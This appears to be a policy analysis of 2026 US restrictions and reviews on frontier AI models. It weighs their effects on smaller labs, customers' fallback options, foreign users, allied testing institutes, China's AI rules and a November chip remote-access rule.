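A federal review probably takes about as much staff time at a small lab as at a large one. OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington while the government tested GPT-5.6. If that took ten engineers, it would hardly affect OpenAI, but a start-up with 40 engineers would have to spare a quarter of them. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House also largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings.

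However, most small labs will never build a model that crosses the threshold. The publicly known restrictions fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, and there seems to be no public case of a smaller American lab having to delay a launch. So far the review has mainly burdened the leading labs, but it could start to protect them once a challenger gets close to the frontier and has to go through the review for the first time.

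That challenger could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, because the framework exempts open-weight models. A company with a big lead is unlikely to do this because it would lose its exclusive right to sell the model, but a company in fourth place has less to lose. The policy therefore gives weaker competitors a reason to publish their weights, which nobody can reverse.

The companies' lobbying mostly matches what they sell. According to 高, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia belong to an alliance that opposes early restrictions on open-weight models, and they argue that such restrictions would let a few closed labs dominate the market. Nvidia also sells chips to people who run those models. OpenAI wants one national standard instead of differing state laws. Google has proposed a federally supervised, industry-backed body to check voluntary safety audits. Anthropic supports a government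 power to block dangerous models, which is less obviously self-serving because the power would apply to its own products first, though critics such as Sacks would reply that the company could withstand the delay.

### What a customer can use instead

A customer who loses a model can return to an older one, switch to another lab or run an open-weight model.

Switching to the older model is usually easiest. Most Fable 5 users could move to Claude Opus 4.8 the same day, under the same account and contract. This works badly for anyone who bought Fable 5 to do something Opus 4.8 could not.

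Switching labs takes longer. A company that has built a product around one model has to rewrite some of the instructions it gives the model and repeat its tests, and a hospital may also need to approve the new supplier. The rival's best model may be unavailable too, as GPT-5.6 was for most customers in the last days of the Fable 5 ban. Companies that already had accounts with several labs were in a much better position, and the June order gave others a reason to open a second account.

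A customer with an open-weight model has a copy that neither the developer nor an official can switch off, though how good a substitute it is depends on the job. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to a CNBC story republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Kimi K3 appeared 38 days after Fable 5, so by that measure the 19-day ban took up half of the time in which Fable 5 had a clear lead over open-weight competitors.

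Hacking is probably an exception. RUSI found that open-weight models were catching up with closed models on hacking benchmarks, but closed models still had an advantage in the hardest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. A firm that wants help with customer emails can therefore switch to an open-weight model more easily than a firm searching its own code for flaws.

By December the closed labs had moved ahead again with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the best open-weight models were some months behind. Most of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, but customers who wanted to avoid Chinese models had more choice than in the summer. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

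The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. If a company had 100 such tasks and Opus cost $1 for each, Opus would solve 85 for $100 and Ergo would solve 65 for $10. If the company could tell which tasks Ergo had failed, it could send only those 35 to Opus and spend $45 in total. If officials then withdrew Opus, Ergo would still solve 65 of the tasks, but people would have to do the other 35.

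Opus 5.5 is not Anthropic's best model, so Ergo is further behind the frontier than those scores suggest. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, so a company that insists on an American model may have to accept a weaker one.

### Models that nobody can recall

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and CNAS points out that skilled users can remove its safeguards. Reviewing American open-weight models before release would do little about Chinese ones, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen family. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The review depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, and Moonshot has little reason to want that.

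Officials have more influence over the companies that host these models. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has, so many customers will rent cloud servers to run one. In 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios reports that the administration also considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply, and issuing an official warning against using their models.

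Any of these measures could stop a bank in Ohio from renting Kimi K3 from an American cloud company, but none would stop a bank in Jakarta from running it on local servers. They would also deprive American start-ups of a cheap product that the exemption in the review framework keeps available. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. CNAS favors limiting Chinese firms' access where the risk justifies it and helping American developers offer good open-weight models of their own. That seems more likely to win foreign customers than a ban that applies only in the United States.

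### What foreign customers learned in June

The organisations that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June came from countries including India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. A week later Anthropic began upgrading its partners to Mythos 5, and three days after that the government ordered it to cut off every foreigner.

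When Commerce eased the order on 26 June, it approved only American institutions. Britain's BT and Japan's Hitachi had recently joined Glasswing, so they presumably had to wait unless an American subsidiary was on the list. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated that they now depended on decisions in Washington. Dario Amodei and other AI executives met European leaders at the G7 summit in France that month, but RUSI writes that the talks were inconclusive.

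Governments and companies are now spending more on alternatives. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would help design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. The European Commission proposed a technological sovereignty package covering open-source software, cloud computing and AI. RUSI thinks the American restrictions will encourage this push, but they cannot have started it, because the Commission would have needed months to prepare such a package.

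In November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned to build seven large AI computing centres, or "gigafactories", for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). She estimated that technological sovereignty as a whole would cost €500 billion or more. EUbusiness (2026) reports that the EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030.

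The gigafactory plan is small compared with what frontier labs spend. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and a year at that rate would probably cost more than all seven centres. The centres would also depend on American-designed chips, at least at first.

If Washington cut off another model, companies could still use European computing capacity to run Mistral Large 4 or a Chinese open-weight model. That capacity would do much less to secure access to Claude. The June order applied to foreign users wherever they were, so German customers would have lost access even if Anthropic had moved its servers to Frankfurt.

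Outside Europe, several countries had begun building on open-weight models before the June order. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme uses Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Chile announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February. These projects may well gain customers from the American restrictions, but nobody has published figures showing that they have.

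The US government was also trying to sell more American AI abroad. On 6 July, six days after Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5, the department announced that companies had submitted 78 applications for official support to export complete AI packages, from chips to apps (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion*, 2026). A foreign ministry considering one of these packages would want to know what happens if Commerce sends another letter. Satellite buyers had the same worry, and some stopped using American parts.

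A supplier's promise to challenge a government order may not help customers much. Microsoft assured European customers in 2025 that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services there. A lawsuit might eventually restore a service, but Anthropic switched off its models on the day it received the order, and a customer would need an alternative during the case.

### Can allies test American models?

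Britain's AI Security Institute produced much of the publicly available independent evidence about Mythos Preview. In September the White House asked American labs not to give the institute new models until the US government had reviewed them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that an official said this was "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic withheld a model from the institute for the second time in a month.

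The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes the September decision as an order that led Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1, while *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as a request. The labs complied in either case. Both accounts of the reversal rely on the Telegraph. Britain has regained access, but no public rule protects it.

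Keeping the British institute out would also have hurt American customers. America's own testing centre had stopped publishing evaluations in June, so they would have had even less independent evidence about new models.

The European Union, by contrast, has legal powers over companies that sell there. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and bring in outside experts. Since August it has also been able to restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. RUSI notes that labs are reluctant to give the EU access because it is a regulator. If the US government asked a lab to withhold a model from foreign testers and the Commission demanded access to it, the lab might have to delay the model's European launch to satisfy both.

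### China's rules for its own companies

Many Chinese developers have to wait for approval before releasing AI services at home, although David Sacks assumed otherwise when he warned about a "DMV for AI". The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a security assessment and an algorithm filing before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Such services must also uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese lab may have to spend time on political censorship that an American lab doesn't need to do.

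Those rules apply only to systems offered to the public in China, so they leave room for private research and for sales to foreign customers, which the American order of June specifically blocked. Sacks's point is weak for the Chinese home market but stronger for the markets where Chinese and American labs compete.

China also restricts travel by its AI workers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. Unlike the American order, which denied foreign engineers access to a model, these measures limit Chinese engineers' contact with foreigners. They may protect trade secrets, but they also make it harder to sell abroad and to recruit people who want to travel.

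Anyone can download Kimi K3 and study it, but the weights do not reveal everything about how Moonshot trained the model, and the best engineers could presumably build the next one. This may explain why the engineers are guarded so closely even though their companies can publish the models.

Beijing has limited its companies' access to chips too. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. This helped Chinese chipmakers but hurt Chinese AI labs, which wanted the best hardware they could get.

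### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese labs could work around American chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop this. Companies now need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

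The rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter to Anthropic, because a chip is a physical product that export law plainly covers. Commerce can attach conditions to the chip without having to argue that renting it out is an export.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses these chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Going from a release every six months to one every year would raise the average age of its newest major model from three months to six. The rule could therefore put Moonshot's customers another three months behind on average, even if each new model caught up as well as before. A 30-day American review would delay US models by less than that.

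This is close to a best case for the rule, because Commerce may grant some licences, Chinese labs may find other suppliers, and RUSI notes that Chinese companies are getting better at making their own chips. The rule also doesn't affect models people have already downloaded. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Amazon would benefit if Chinese competitors progressed more slowly. The losers would include data-centre owners who rent to Chinese labs and customers worldwide who use Chinese models because they are cheap, including many in the United States.

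### Losing customers or keeping a lead

Critics argue that the June restrictions push customers towards China. When Kimi K3 appeared, Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." In a Reuters report carried by Hiru News, Kate Koren, a former Commerce official now at CSIS, argued more cautiously that China was more likely to catch up the longer American companies lacked a reliable way to release new models widely.

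Supporters reply that Chinese labs can use distillation to copy a model that is on general sale, and that Chinese intelligence services can use the model too. A Commerce Department spokesman told Semafor that the June restrictions were a way to keep America's lead in AI while protecting its security.

Kimi K3 does not settle the argument for either side. Moonshot must have begun work on it well before the June order, so the order cannot explain how good the model was. Copying Fable 5 is not a convincing explanation either, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 19 days in total when Kimi K3 appeared. The restrictions could have affected how many customers were willing to try the Chinese model, but by 17 July both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were back on general sale.

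The labs' customer records would be better evidence. American and foreign users lost Fable 5 at the same moment and got it back on the same day, but only foreign users had reason to think Washington might target them again. If foreign companies returned at a lower rate than American ones, or moved more of their work to other suppliers over the next six months, Anthropic probably lost business beyond the 19 days because of the order. If both groups returned at the same rate, the claim about lost markets would look much weaker, at least for short bans.

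Testing the claim that restrictions protect a lead requires comparing models. Anthropic has sold its Fable models to the public but limited its Mythos models to selected organisations since April. If Chinese labs quickly match Fable's abilities but take much longer to match Mythos at writing exploits, limited access may be slowing them down. Exploit writing may also be harder, so researchers would need to check whether the gap shrinks after a lab sells a model with those abilities to the public.

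Moonshot's next model will provide evidence of whether the chip rule works. The company released Kimi K3 in July 2026. If its next comparable model arrives in early 2027 and performs as well as the American models of the time, the rule will have achieved little. A gap of a year or more would suggest that the rule worked, unless Chinese labs with plenty of domestic chips also slowed down.
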